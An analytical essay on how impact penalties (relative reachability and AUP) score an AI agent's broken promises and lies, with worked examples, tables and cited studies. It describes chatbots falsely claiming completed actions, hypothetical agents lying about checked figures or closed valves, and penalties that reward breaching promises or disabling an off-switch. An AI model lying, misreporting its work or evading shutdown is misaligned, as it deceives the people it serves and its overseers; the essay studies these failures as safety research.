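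Tang and colleagues gave four fairly small open-weight models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar favours. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their responses failed: 37.2% promised something the assistant couldn't do, and 8.7% claimed to have done something it hadn't. The automatic checker tends to flag too many responses, but at least 31.5% failed even by the most cautious count. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of responses, though it graded its own replies.

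The closest match to the late report comes from the tests in which the assistant had a scheduler and could have kept its word. After Tang and colleagues set aside replies that mainly asked the user for details, the open-weight models still failed to make a scheduling call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. An impact measure may penalize the assistant for setting the reminder, because this adds an entry to a calendar, while forgetting to set it adds nothing.

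### The five o'clock deadline in numbers

To compare keeping the promise with breaking it, suppose the model tracks only whether the vase is intact or broken and whether the report is pending, sent on time or missed. These two features give six states. "Missed" means only that five o'clock has passed without a report. The model doesn't distinguish between different times before the deadline.

The vase is intact, the report is pending, and the agent has one step left before the five o'clock deadline. It can send the report, do nothing, or break the vase, which leaves no time to send the report. Nobody can mend the vase once it is broken, and nothing the agent does after five can change whether the report arrived on time.

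We first score the agent's options using RR without a discount. After a no-op, the agent can still reach two states. The report is missed in both, and the vase is intact in one and broken in the other. If the agent sends the report instead, it can no longer reach either state, so RR is 2/6 = 0.33. It can now reach the two states in which the report arrived on time, but RR ignores gains, and counting them would only double the penalty. If the agent breaks the vase and misses the deadline, it loses only one state compared with the no-op, the one with an intact vase and a missed report, so RR is 1/6 = 0.17.

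For AUP, let γ = 0.9 and take two auxiliary reward functions. One gives 1 per step while the vase is intact, and the other gives 1 per step once the report has arrived on time.

| Auxiliary reward | Q if the agent sends the report | Q if it does nothing | Q if it breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step while the vase is intact | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 per step once the report has arrived on time | 9 | 0 | 0 |
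| Penalty compared with doing nothing | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The scale is 10, the total after a no-op, so keeping the promise and breaking the vase both score 0.9 and breaking the promise scores 0. At λ = 0.67, the agent's penalty for sending the report is 0.6. The agent will still send the report if doing so is its task and earns a reward of 1, but if the promise was a courtesy that earns no task reward, the agent does better by breaking it.

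The designer cannot make the penalty register the breach by choosing other auxiliary functions, because no choice can raise the score for doing nothing. Adding 28 functions unrelated to the vase or the report, each worth 10, lowers both scores of 0.9 to about 0.03 and leaves the breach at 0. Adding one that gives a reward of 1 per step once the report is missed makes the order worse, because keeping the promise then scores 18/19 = 0.95 and breaking the vase scores 9/19 = 0.47.

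The other two baselines aren't defined to compare the no-op with itself, so they could in principle do better. Here are all the scores.

| What the agent does at the deadline | RR, starting state | RR, inaction | RR, stepwise | AUP, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the report | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| Does nothing | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase and misses the deadline | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.9 |

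In the starting state, the agent can reach all six states. Once the deadline has passed with the vase intact, it can reach only two, whether or not it sent the report. Keeping the promise and breaking it therefore both score 4/6 = 0.67. RR is measuring the passing of the deadline, which the agent couldn't have prevented. Breaking the vase would add 1/6 to the score.

AUP with a starting-state baseline can penalise missing the deadline more than sending the report, but only if the auxiliary functions favour sending it on time. A function that rewards an on-time report has a value of 9 in the starting state. Sending the report raises this to 10, a change of 1, and missing the deadline lowers it to 0, a change of 9. But if the designer adds the opposite function, which rewards a missed report, the total change is 10 in both cases. Even without the opposite function, missing the deadline would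 get the same penalty if the agent had never promised anyone a report.

The plain inaction baseline gives the same scores as the stepwise one, because an agent that had done nothing since the beginning would also have left the vase intact and missed the report. But the agent receives this penalty again at every later step, as it did for the rescued vase. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty of 0.33 for keeping the promise adds up to 3.3.

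The comparison is also odd if the agent made the promise after the episode began, because an agent that had done nothing would never have made it. The report would still be missing, but nobody would be owed it.

A similar point came up in the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). Vika is the forum name of Victoria Krakovna, first author on the RR paper. A reader felt that killing someone by doing nothing was different from merely not killing them, and asked whether impact measures could take such judgements into account. She answered that they don't. If nobody had deployed the agent and someone died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the agent's impact. This reasonably separates what the agent causes from what would have happened anyway, but it doesn't work for promises, because an undeployed agent has made none.

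### Promises broken by acting

If an agent promises not to do something, it can keep the promise by doing nothing. Suppose it promises a colleague to leave the three o'clock slot in a meeting room free for her, then books it for someone else. The breach is an action, so its score can be above 0.

The score is still small, because the agent can cancel the booking. If the features are the vase and whether the slot is free or booked, RR is 0 without a discount and 0.0475 with γᵣ = 0.9, the same as for switching a lamp. If AUP uses one function that rewards an intact vase and another that rewards a free slot, the agent loses one step of the second reward by booking the slot, so the penalty is 0.9 and the score is 0.9/20 = 0.045. Booking a slot that the agent hadn't promised to anyone would score the same.

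The agent then only has to leave the booking alone. Each step of waiting is a no-op, so its penalty is 0. By three o'clock nobody can give the colleague her slot back, but the agent has received only the small penalty for an act it could have undone.

An inaction rollout captures the delayed effect. Let the slot feature have four values: free or booked before three o'clock, and left free or used by someone else afterwards. With the vase, there are eight states. If the comparison extends past three o'clock, the agent's booking leads to a used slot and the no-op leads to a free one. Two of the eight states would have been reachable after the no-op but are not reachable after the booking, so RR is 0.25. This penalty is substantial, but an ordinary booking gets the same one.

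But the rollout also penalises the agent for putting the breach right. Once it has booked the slot, the default is that someone else uses the room. Cancelling the booking changes that default and adds another 0.25 to the penalty, whereas leaving the booking in place adds nothing.

Vika describes the same fault with a car. The agent accelerates towards its destination, and if it then does nothing, the car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The rollout penalizes the agent for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. The collision then becomes the default, so the agent has no incentive to stop and would probably be penalized for stopping. Vika prefers the plain inaction baseline, which would also work for the meeting room, since an agent that had done nothing would have left the slot free. But because that baseline favours doing nothing, it helps with promises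 to refrain and works against promises to act, such as the five o'clock report, where it gives the wrong order.

An agent can also break a promise by making it impossible to keep. For example, at three o'clock it could delete the only copy of the data it needs for the report. With a feature for whether the data still exist in place of the vase, there are again six states. The agent can reach all six after a no-op, but after the deletion it can reach only the two in which the data are gone and the report is pending or missed, so RR is 4/6 = 0.67.

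The score would be the same if nobody were waiting for the report, so it doesn't show that the penalty detects the broken promise. It also depends on when the two futures are compared. If the agent's model rolls both forward past five o'clock, as Turner and colleagues' method would with a long enough rollout, the report is missed in both, because no-ops don't send reports. The only remaining difference is the lost data, and RR falls to 1/6, or about 0.17. The rollout needed to detect the booking therefore removes most of the penalty here.

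### Replacing the no-op with a better default

All these results depend on comparing the agent with one that does nothing, so a designer might look for a better baseline. For the car that crashes if the agent does nothing, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline that follows the road, so that spilling coffee would count against the agent. They add that such a baseline can be hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider asking experts to write a policy known to be safe, but note that this can take a long time and isn't always feasible. They say that finding safe baselines is an open problem for tasks that need continuous control, such as driving.

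The equivalent default for promises would be to do what you promised. At the five o'clock deadline, the default action is then to send the report, so keeping the promise scores 0 and both measures penalize breaking it. Doing nothing makes the two states with an on-time report unreachable, which gives an RR penalty of 0.33. For AUP, the default is worth 10 under the vase function and 9 under the report function, so the scale is 19 and doing nothing scores 9/19 = 0.47.

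This also gives RR a new fault. If the agent breaks the vase as well as missing the deadline, RR is still 0.33. RR counts only states reachable from the baseline, and missing the deadline has already made both of them unreachable, so breaking the vase adds nothing to the penalty. AUP avoids this fault and scores the combination at 18/19 ≈ 0.95.

Even with this default, the size of the penalty has little to do with the promise. Suppose the agent has promised to switch on a lamp and doesn't. It can still switch the lamp on later, so RR is 0 without a discount and 0.0475 with one. But if the colleague needed the light at that moment, switching it on later doesn't keep the promise.

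A harder problem is that this default may already contain the norm it is supposed to help detect. Unlike following the road, which is the same policy whatever anyone has said to the car, "do what you undertook" changes with every promise. If the colleague releases the agent from its promise at half past four, the default at five has to go back to the no-op, and sending the report will again incur a penalty of 0.33. The designer therefore needs a record of promises and releases to compute the default.

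Tang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on commitments between software agents, list what such a record must contain: who owes the act, to whom, what the act is, the condition that triggers it, the time allowed and what would release the agent. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) defines a commitment in a Markov decision process as a set of states, a time and a probability. The agent must follow a policy that puts it in one of those states at that time with at least that probability. For the report, the set is the two states in which it arrived on time, the time is five o'clock, and the probability might be 0.95.

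This definition separates a broken commitment from a bad result. In one of their examples, an agent commits to reaching a certain state in two steps with a probability of at least 0.8. After the first step, it may be in a state from which no plan has that high a chance. The agent has still honoured the commitment, because its policy met the threshold when it set out. Likewise, if the mail server fails at one minute to five, the agent may end up in the "missed" state without having broken its commitment in this sense. Whether people would excuse it depends on what they took the promise to cover, but the final state isn't enough to decide either question.

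The default also has to be possible. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (2020) calls a commitment feasible if at least one policy satisfies it, and computes the highest probability that the agent could guarantee by a given time. If a chatbot with no scheduler promises to send a reminder tomorrow, it has no policy that delivers the reminder. "Do what you undertook" then specifies no action, so the designer needs another rule for setting the baseline.

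Once the designer has the record and has decided that the agent should do what it requires, the default encodes the norm. The designer can then detect a breach by comparing what the agent did with what it owed, much as Shi and colleagues compared each choice with its announcement. Reachability determines only the size of the penalty, and the lamp example shows that it can be a poor guide to size.

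A designer could reasonably build the rule that promises bind into the baseline, since every baseline encodes something. Turner and colleagues describe each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to be arranged in a way that suits the right goal. But the penalty for a breach would then come from that rule, and the designer would have given up the main attraction of an impact measure, which is that nobody has to list the wrongs in advance. Vika writes in the same comments that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen, and that specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid.

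In that discussion, Turner suggested a middle way, which was to train a simpler policy as the default to help encode what should normally happen. If the training examples came from people who keep their promises, the designer would not have to write a rule about keeping them. The trained policy would still need information about what the agent had promised, and it would also reproduce the failings in its training data. For example, a default trained on the behavior of the people in the Korean study of shared chatbot accounts would include snooping.

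In the deadline example, the trained default would have to keep promises more than half the time for AUP to penalize breaking one more than keeping it. Suppose the default sends a promised report with probability q and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value under the report function is 9q, so breaking the promise has an AUP penalty of 9q and keeping it has a penalty of 9(1 − q). With q = 0.8, breaking the promise has the larger penalty, 7.2 compared with 1.8, although the agent is still penalized for keeping its word. The models in Shi and colleagues' games kept to their announcements in about 43.4% of scenarios. That figure may be too low for ordinary promises, because the announcements were assigned and the games often rewarded breaking them. But a default that kept promises at that rate would give a penalty of 5.1 for sending the report and 3.9 for leaving the colleague without it.

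## Scoring a small lie

Suppose an agent tells a colleague that it has checked a figure in her report. It hasn't, though the figure happens to be right. If the agent's model records only that it sent a message, the lie gets the same score as an honest answer. If the model also tracks what she believes, and the agent could correct her belief in one step, RR gives the lie one hundredth of the broken vase's score. The lie's score gets close to the vase's only if the agent can't undo the false belief, or if the model predicts that she will act on it and cause a lasting change.

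According to *Lying and Deception*, the standard philosophical definition of lying is saying something you believe to be false, intending to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that no definition is universally accepted. The dictionary definition requires the statement to be false, whereas the philosophical one requires only that the speaker believes it is. The agent's claim is a lie under both. But both definitions depend on what the speaker intends and on whether the words match the facts or the speaker's beliefs, and neither penalty takes these as inputs.

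### When the state records only the message

Suppose the state records only whether the vase is intact and whether the agent has sent a message. Sending "I've checked it" then leads to the same next state as sending "I haven't checked it", so the two get the same score. Reading the private letter scored the same as doing nothing for the same reason.

Here the two messages match each other but differ from the no-op, so the score can be above 0. If the agent can't recall a sent message, either answer makes the two states without a message unreachable, and undiscounted RR is 0.5, the same as for the vase. If the agent can delete the message without leaving a trace, either answer scores 0.

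Adding the agent's message to the state doesn't help RR distinguish a lie from the truth. If the message feature has three values (none, "checked" and "not checked"), combining it with the vase's two conditions gives six states. After either message, the agent can no longer reach four of them, so both messages score 4/6 = 0.67. Adding a feature for whether the agent has checked the figure leaves both scores at 0.67, because RR doesn't compare that feature with the message.

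### Adding the listener's belief

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, use the title term for unrequested changes to what someone knows or believes. RR can register such a change only if the state includes the belief. Suppose, then, that the state has two features: the colleague's belief about whether the agent has checked the figure, which is true or false, and the vase, which is intact or broken. At the start, she correctly believes that the agent hasn't checked the figure, and the vase is intact. The agent can change her belief in one step by telling her something, and can change it back in one more. It can also break the vase in one step, but nobody can mend it.

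With γᵣ = 0.99, the reachability of the four states is as follows.

| State | After a no-op | After the lie | After breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, intact vase | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| False belief, intact vase | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| True belief, broken vase | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 1 |
| False belief, broken vase | 0.9801 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sum of losses | | 0.0199 | 1.99 |

The lie puts both true-belief states one step further away, and RR ignores the two states that it brings closer. Dividing by the number of states gives

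RR of the lie = (1 − 0.99²)/4 ≈ 0.005

RR of the vase = (1 + 0.99)/4 = 0.4975

Since 1 − 0.99² = (1 − 0.99)(1 + 0.99), the penalty for the lie is exactly 1 − 0.99, or one hundredth, of the penalty for the vase. Adding more features wouldn't change this ratio if they are independent and the agent changes one at a time, because they scale both penalties equally.

The hundredth comes entirely from the discount, γᵣ. Krakovna and colleagues ran their experiments with γᵣ at 0.99 and at 1. At 1, the lie scores 0, because the agent can still reach every state. At 0.999, its penalty would be a thousandth of the penalty for breaking a vase. A designer would normally choose the discount without thinking about lies.

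At 0.99, a hundred lies receive the same total penalty as one broken vase if the colleague learns the truth from someone else before each new lie. Repeating a lie that she already believes changes nothing and scores 0. A hundred lies, each about a different matter, also receive the same total penalty as one broken vase, even if nobody ever corrects them.

The penalty depends on how quickly the agent could correct the lie, whether or not it ever does. If correcting her belief would take k steps, the penalty is 1 − 0.99ᵏ times the penalty for breaking the vase. That is about a tenth for ten steps and half for 69. If the agent tells the same lie to a visitor it can never contact again, the penalty is the same as for breaking the vase. So RR can penalize a trivial lie heavily, but only because the agent can no longer correct it.

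Raising β, the weight on the penalty, can deter an ordinary correctable lie, but a β that high can also deter useful tasks. If claiming to have checked the figure earns the agent a reward of 1, β has to be above 201 for the penalty to outweigh the reward. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a reward of 50 for completing the task. If making an omelette earned that reward and breaking an egg scored the same as breaking the vase, the penalty for one egg at that β would be 100, and the agent would never make the omelette.

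### Why a correction costs as much as a lie

Now suppose the colleague wrongly believes that the agent has checked the figure, and the agent tells her that it hasn't. This puts the two false-belief states one step further away, so the losses again sum to 0.0199 and the score is again 0.005.

| Her belief beforehand | What the agent tells her | Her belief afterwards | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | The truth | True | 0 |
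| True | A lie | False | 0.005 |
| False | The truth | True | 0.005 |
| False | A lie that confirms her mistake | False | 0 |

The penalty depends on how much her belief changes, in either direction. If she already assumes that the agent has checked the figure and asks only to confirm it, falsely answering "yes" adds no penalty, while admitting that it hasn't adds 0.005. An agent that lies and later admits it is also penalized twice, once for the lie and once for the correction, while an agent that never corrects the lie is penalized only once.

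If the agent checks the figure without telling her, her belief that nobody has checked it becomes false, which adds 0.005 to the penalty. When the agent then tells her, her belief becomes true again, which adds another 0.005. The penalty for checking the figure and reporting it is therefore twice the penalty for falsely claiming to have checked it, and raising β widens the gap. The agent gets the lowest penalty by leaving the figure unchecked and telling her so.

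Both scores are much higher if she starts with no opinion. Suppose her belief can be absent, true or false, and that it can't become absent again once the agent has told her something. There are now six states, and a lie and a true answer both score about 0.33, because either one makes the states where she has no opinion permanently unreachable. This is the same fault that made RR penalize the agent for reading the canteen's opening hours.

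An honest mistake also scores the same as a lie. If the agent misreads a log and sincerely reports that it has checked the figure, the colleague ends up with the same false belief. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception in a way that separates the two cases. An agent deceives someone about a proposition if it intentionally causes that person's decision, the person falsely believes the proposition, and the agent doesn't believe it. RR with a belief feature registers only the second condition, and only as a change in belief.

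A designer could break the symmetry by weighting the states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this as a way to reflect that people value some states more than others, and propose learning the weights from human feedback. If the false-belief states had a weight of zero, correcting a mistake would score 0 and the penalty for the lie would be about a fiftieth of the penalty for breaking the vase. But the preference for true beliefs would then come from whoever supplied the weights, and the measure would still penalize an honest mistake as much as a lie.

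AUP gives similar numbers, but the ratio depends on the auxiliary functions. Let γ = 0.99, and suppose one function gives a reward of 1 for each step the vase is intact and another gives 1 for each step the colleague's belief is true. After a no-op, the agent can attain a value of 100 on each function. The lie loses the agent one step of the second reward, so it scores 0.99/200 = 0.00495. Breaking the vase scores 99/200 = 0.495, so the lie's penalty is again a hundredth of the vase's. If we add two functions that reward a broken vase and a false belief, the lie scores 0.005 and the vase 0.25. The ratio rises to about a fiftieth because AUP counts gains as well as losses.

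Even with only the first two functions, AUP penalizes telling a mistaken colleague the truth. Doing so now instead of one step later raises the value of the "true belief" function by 0.99, and AUP takes the absolute value of that change. The correction scores 0.99/198 = 0.005, very slightly more than the lie, although the only auxiliary function about beliefs rewards true ones. A version that counted only losses would score the correction at 0 but would lose AUP's protection against disabling the off-switch.

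Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate utilities, including an AUP penalty and a truthfulness utility, so the design doesn't rely on AUP to catch lies. The truthfulness utility is +1 if every sentence the agent utters is true and −1 if any is false, so a single lie lowers the agent's total utility by twice the truthfulness weight. Nayebi sets that weight high enough that this loss always exceeds the most the agent could gain by lying, counting both a lower AUP penalty and a better task result.

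The design gives a small lie the same −1 as a large one. An honest mistake about something the agent can't observe also gets −1, because the design tests whether a statement is true, not whether the agent believes it. Unlike AUP, though, it does distinguish the lie from the correction. The AUP part of the design involves only the agent's own beliefs about the state of the world. The evidence for the design consists of proofs about an idealized game in which a human can switch the agent off, so it doesn't show how well a real system could judge whether its sentences are true.

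### When the listener acts on the lie

So far the colleague has believed the lie but not acted on it. Suppose instead that she is about to repair a tap, and the agent falsely tells her that it has closed the valve under the sink. If the agent had said nothing, she would have closed the valve herself. If she believes the lie, she will take the tap apart three steps from now with the valve still open, and the water will permanently ruin the wooden floor.

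An inaction rollout can catch this, because the flood follows the lie but not the no-op. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, while Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps. In the RR formula, they replace the reachability of each state x with its rollout value:

RV(s; x) = (1 − γ) × Σₖ γᵏ R(sₖ; x)

Here sₖ is the state after k no-ops from s. The weights (1 − γ)γᵏ add up to 1, so RV is an average weighted toward earlier steps. If nothing changes during the no-ops, RV equals the ordinary reachability, and the lie about the figure still scores 0.005.

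For the valve, the features are her belief and whether the floor is sound or ruined. Reachability is undiscounted here, so that a lie with no consequences would score 0, and the rollout uses γ = 0.99. Until she takes the tap apart, the agent could still warn her, so it can reach all four states whether or not it lied. From the third step on, if it lied, it can reach only the two states with a ruined floor instead of all four. Those later steps have a combined weight of 0.99³ = 0.97, so the lie scores 0.97 × 2/4 = 0.485. Ruining the floor directly would have scored 0.5.

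The off-switch example from Turner and colleagues shows how much a rollout can matter. The penalty for disabling the switch is 1 without a rollout, but 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount of 0.996, when the comparison is with an agent that has actually shut down. The version of AUP they trained without a model, and therefore without rollouts, disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. A lie that the agent could correct on the next step is similar, because a one-step comparison measures only the delay and not the flood.

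The rollout needs a model of the listener. Krakovna and colleagues used perfect models of their gridworlds to compute the no-op futures, as did Turner and colleagues. A perfect model is reasonable for a conveyor belt but not for a colleague. If the model assumes that the colleague always checks valves herself, the flood disappears from the rollout and the lie scores 0. If it gives her a 10% chance of relying on what the agent said, and we average over the outcomes, the lie scores 0.0485. Klassen and colleagues point out that people fail to draw inferences, hold conflicting beliefs and forget things, and they call for more realistic models of belief. They suggest that one might ask a sufficiently advanced language model what people would believe in a given situation.

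Their own experiments show that a penalty can make an agent careful about a person's beliefs when it has a good model of that person. In one, a robot crosses a kitchen with a wet floor and a warning sign. If the robot knocks over the sign, a human who can't see that the floor is wet slips and loses 10 points. Their robot went round the sign and lost 2 points by doing so, while a robot with no penalty and one that assumed the human could see everything both knocked it over. But the researchers wrote the human's possible behavior by hand, and their method scores the effect on the human's prospects instead of on the robot's options. They also acknowledge that it has no direct way to penalize a false belief, so a lie that doesn't hurt the listener's prospects would score 0 there too.

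The rollout also has to last long enough to include the harm. Turner and colleagues tested planning agents that looked ahead to the ninth time step. On their boards, the length made no difference as long as the relevant events fell within it. If the colleague is going to repair the tap tomorrow, a nine-step rollout will end before the flood. The average that Krakovna and colleagues use has no cut-off, but it gives later steps less weight. At γ = 0.99, the valve lie scores 0.18 if she acts after 100 steps and about 0.00002 if she acts after 1,000. If each step lasts a second, 1,000 steps is less than 17 minutes.

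Even then, the consequence counts only if it appears in the state and lasts. If the model has no feature for the floor, the flood can't affect the score. If the floor dries out and the agent could return the kitchen to how it was, undiscounted RR is 0 again, even though the colleague spent her afternoon mopping.

### What the agent does after the lie

Both rollouts assume that the agent does nothing after its message. Suppose it tells the colleague that the valve is closed while on its way to close it. It will get there in time, but in the rollout it never arrives, so the statement scores 0.485, as if the floor were lost. Lindner and colleagues make the same objection using an agent that jumps but, in the rollout, can't prepare its landing. They recommend developing other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy. *(In)action rollouts* also notes that the rollout policy needn't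 be inaction.

If the penalty is calculated with the agent's current policy, saying "it's closed" a moment too early would score 0. That seems about right as a measure of damage to the floor, but the statement would still be a small lie. Using the current policy also makes the score depend on the agent predicting its own behavior correctly, so an agent that wrongly expects to close the valve would get no penalty for the flood.

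A rollout can also penalize true statements. Suppose the valve is closed and the agent says so. The colleague then replaces the old tap and throws it away, which she wouldn't have done if the agent had said nothing. The features are now the tap (old or new) and the floor (sound or ruined), and we compare the futures after she has finished, without a discount. Her work makes the two states with the old tap unreachable, so the true statement scores 2/4 = 0.5. If the agent had lied and she had replaced the tap and flooded the floor, only one state would remain reachable, and the lie would score 3/4 = 0.75. The true statement's penalty is therefore two thirds of the lie's.

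Telling the truth can do more harm than saying nothing. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a virtual assistant that correctly tells a man during a pandemic that the mall is open, so he goes and gets infected. It makes sense for a penalty based on consequences to count this harm, but the harm doesn't come from dishonesty.

### A polite lie

Suppose the colleague asks what the agent thinks of her slides. The agent has rated them as cluttered but tells her they look good, and she would have used them unchanged whatever it said. The two futures differ only in her belief, which the agent could correct in one step. RR is 0 without a discount and 0.005 with one. A longer rollout or a better model of her would add nothing, because there is no later damage. The valve lie scores about a hundred times as much, although in both cases the agent tells her something it believes to be false.

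Many people would accept that ranking, and some would say that the polite lie isn't wrong at all. Klassen and colleagues mention parents who tell their children about the tooth fairy. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets a stricter standard. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026; quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*), it asks Claude not to tell even white lies, such as saying that you love a gift you dislike. A designer could not enforce that rule by using a longer rollout.

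The score for falsely claiming to have checked the figure depends on whether the figure is right. Here it is right, so the report goes out the same whether or not the agent lied, and the lie scores no more than the polite one. If the figure were wrong, the colleague might print a thousand copies with the error, and the lie could score as much as the vase. The agent hasn't checked, so it doesn't know which case it is in and can at best use a probability. If it estimates a 5% chance that the figure is wrong and that she will print it because of the lie, and the misprint would score 0.5, the lie scores 0.025. An overconfident agent that puts the chance at 0.1% would score the same lie at 0.0005. The more confident the agent is in figures it hasn't checked, the smaller the penalty for claiming to have checked them.

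## Adding promises, knowledge and past violations to the state

A defender of the two penalties can fairly reply that these low scores come from poor models. If a designer left vases out of the state, breaking one would score 0 on both RR and AUP, but the fault would lie in the model. Whether the agent owes the colleague a report is as much a fact about the world as whether a vase is broken, and so are what the agent knows and whether it has lied.

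The definition of a Markov decision process also supports this view, because it requires the state to contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. Whether the agent promised the report affects whether the colleague waits for it or writes her own, and how much she trusts the agent afterwards. A model that omits promises therefore violates an assumption behind both formulas, and whoever built the model is at fault.

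*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) partly supports this view. It notes that the agent's state representation and sensory input generally determine whether it can observe a side effect. But it also distinguishes observing an effect from recognizing it as undesirable. A robot may see the scratch it made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. Similarly, a richer state lets the agent observe a breach, but RR or AUP won't necessarily penalize the breach more than an innocent act.

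### A permanent violation marker

The simplest addition is a marker that starts clear and is permanently set when the agent commits a wrong. Combined with the vase, it gives four states. Suppose the agent promises to leave a meeting-room slot free for a colleague, then books someone else into it. After a no-op, the agent could have reached all four states. After the booking, it can't reach the two with a clear marker, so RR is 2/4 = 0.5 without a discount and 0.475 with γᵣ = 0.9, the same as for breaking the vase.

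Booking a slot that the agent hadn't promised to anyone leaves the marker clear and scores 0. The marker can also distinguish the private letter from the canteen menu, and a lie from a correction. Adding the agent's memory or the colleague's beliefs to the state didn't distinguish these cases.

But the designer has to program when the marker changes, for example whenever the agent opens a file without the owner's consent or asserts something it doesn't believe. Writing such a rule means writing down the norm. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to avoid defining disruptions through predefined state features. They thought this approach might be enough in a narrow set of environments but was unlikely to scale.

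RR also takes no account of what the marker means, and penalizes the breach only because the marker is permanent. If the designer added a permanent marker for having kept a promise, keeping one would score 0.5 too. If the colleague could clear the violation marker by forgiving the agent, the score would drop. With γᵣ = 0.99 and forgiveness ten steps away, the breach would score about a tenth as much as the vase.

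A single marker also registers only the first breach. It stays set after that, so every later lie or broken promise scores 0. The designer could replace it with a counter that runs from 0 to 10, which gives 22 states when combined with the vase.

| Breaches so far | RR of one more breach | RR of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/22 = 0.09 | 11/22 = 0.50 |
| 5 | 2/22 = 0.09 | 6/22 = 0.27 |
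| 9 | 2/22 = 0.09 | 2/22 = 0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/22 = 0.05 |

Each breach makes states with a lower count unreachable. The agent then has fewer reachable states left to lose, so the penalty for breaking the vase shrinks with each broken promise. The counter is full after ten breaches, so the penalty for the eleventh is 0.

The marker doesn't help with the report due at five o'clock, because doing nothing sets it in the stepwise baseline too. The RR and AUP penalties for breaking the promise are therefore still 0. AUP even penalizes keeping the promise. Suppose γ = 0.9 and there are two auxiliary functions, one giving 1 per step while the vase is intact and the other giving 1 per step while the marker is clear. After a no-op they are worth 10 and 1, because the marker stays clear only for the current step. If the agent sends the report, they are worth 10 each. The AUP penalty is 9/11 = 0.82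 for keeping the promise and 0 for breaking it.

A baseline that starts at the beginning of the episode looks better. If the agent made its promise during the episode, the baseline contains no promise, so its marker is still clear at five. With only the vase and the marker in the state, the undiscounted RR under this baseline is 0.5 for missing the deadline and 0 for sending the report.

This result disappears once the state also records whether the report is pending, sent on time or missed, which makes 12 states. In the baseline, the report is missing but nobody was owed it, and the agent could reach four states. If the agent breaks its promise, it can no longer reach the two of these with a clear marker, so the penalty is 2/12 = 0.17. If it sends the report, it can no longer reach any of the four, so keeping the promise again has the larger penalty, 4/12 = 0.33.

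A designer who can program the marker doesn't need RR to detect the breach. The same program could subtract a fixed amount from the reward each time the agent commits a wrong, and the designer could choose the amount to fit the wrong. If RR sets the penalty instead, its size depends on the baseline and on how many breaches the agent has already committed.

### The whole history as the state

The designer could make the state a complete record of what the agent has done so far, including everything it has promised, read and said. Nobody would then have to choose which acts are wrong and should set a marker.

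Suppose an agent can do nothing, read the private letter or open the canteen menu at each step of a two-step episode. The possible histories form a tree with 1 node at the start, 3 after one step and 9 after two, or 13 in all. The agent can never return to an earlier node, because each step adds to the history.

If the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still reach four nodes: the one it is at and the three that follow. If it reads the letter instead, it can reach none of those four, only four others. Undiscounted RR is therefore 4/13 = 0.31. Opening the menu puts the same four nodes out of reach, so it also scores 0.31.

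The calculation doesn't depend on what the actions are. If the agent could break the vase or switch the lamp instead, both would also score 0.31. Switching the lamp off and on again restores the room but not the history, so no action is reversible any more. RR can no longer distinguish breaking the vase from switching the lamp, which is the kind of distinction it was designed to make. Discounting doesn't help, because with γᵣ = 0.9 every action other than the no-op scores 3.7/13 = 0.28.

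The score does depend on when the agent acts. On the second step, an action makes only one node unreachable and scores 1/13 = 0.08. In an episode of ten steps, the tree has 88,573 nodes, and an action scores 0.33 on the first step but only about 0.00001 on the last. An agent that is going to break a vase would therefore get the lowest score by waiting until the last step. The score also falls as the number of possible actions grows. If the agent can choose among 1,000 actions at each step, its first action scores about 0.001, whether it is a lie or a greeting.

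AUP has the same problem with random auxiliary functions. If each function gives every history an independent random reward, the histories that follow the letter are worth as much on average as those that follow the menu, so the two acts have the same expected penalty. A promise broken by doing nothing still gets a penalty of 0.

The designer could restore the distinctions by merging histories whose differences don't matter. Opening the menu could then lead to the same state as not opening it, while reading the letter would still lead to a separate state. But choosing which histories to merge requires the same judgement about which acts are wrong as programming the marker did.

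### Weights and chosen auxiliary rewards

The designer could also use the state weights that Krakovna and colleagues suggest. They write RR and AUP in a common form that shows what weights can do:

penalty = Σₓ wₓ × f( Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s) )

For RR, x ranges over the states and Vₓ is the reachability of state x. For AUP, x ranges over the auxiliary functions and Vₓ is the value the agent can attain under function x. The function f either keeps only the losses or takes the absolute value of each difference. Because each weight multiplies a difference, weights don't change the penalty for an act that leaves every Vₓ unchanged. They can help only if the state already contains something that the act changes, such as the violation marker.

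Adding the marker can still produce surprising results. Suppose people value an intact vase at 9 and a clear marker at 1, and each state's weight is the total value of what it contains.

| State | Weight | Lost by a breach? | Lost by breaking the vase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact vase, clear marker | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Intact vase, set marker | 9 | No | Yes |
| Broken vase, clear marker | 1 | Yes | No |
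| Broken vase, set marker | 0 | No | No |

If we divide by the total weight of 20, the breach scores 11/20 = 0.55 and breaking the vase scores 19/20 = 0.95. People care only a ninth as much about the breach as about the vase, but the breach scores more than half as high because both acts make the best state unreachable.

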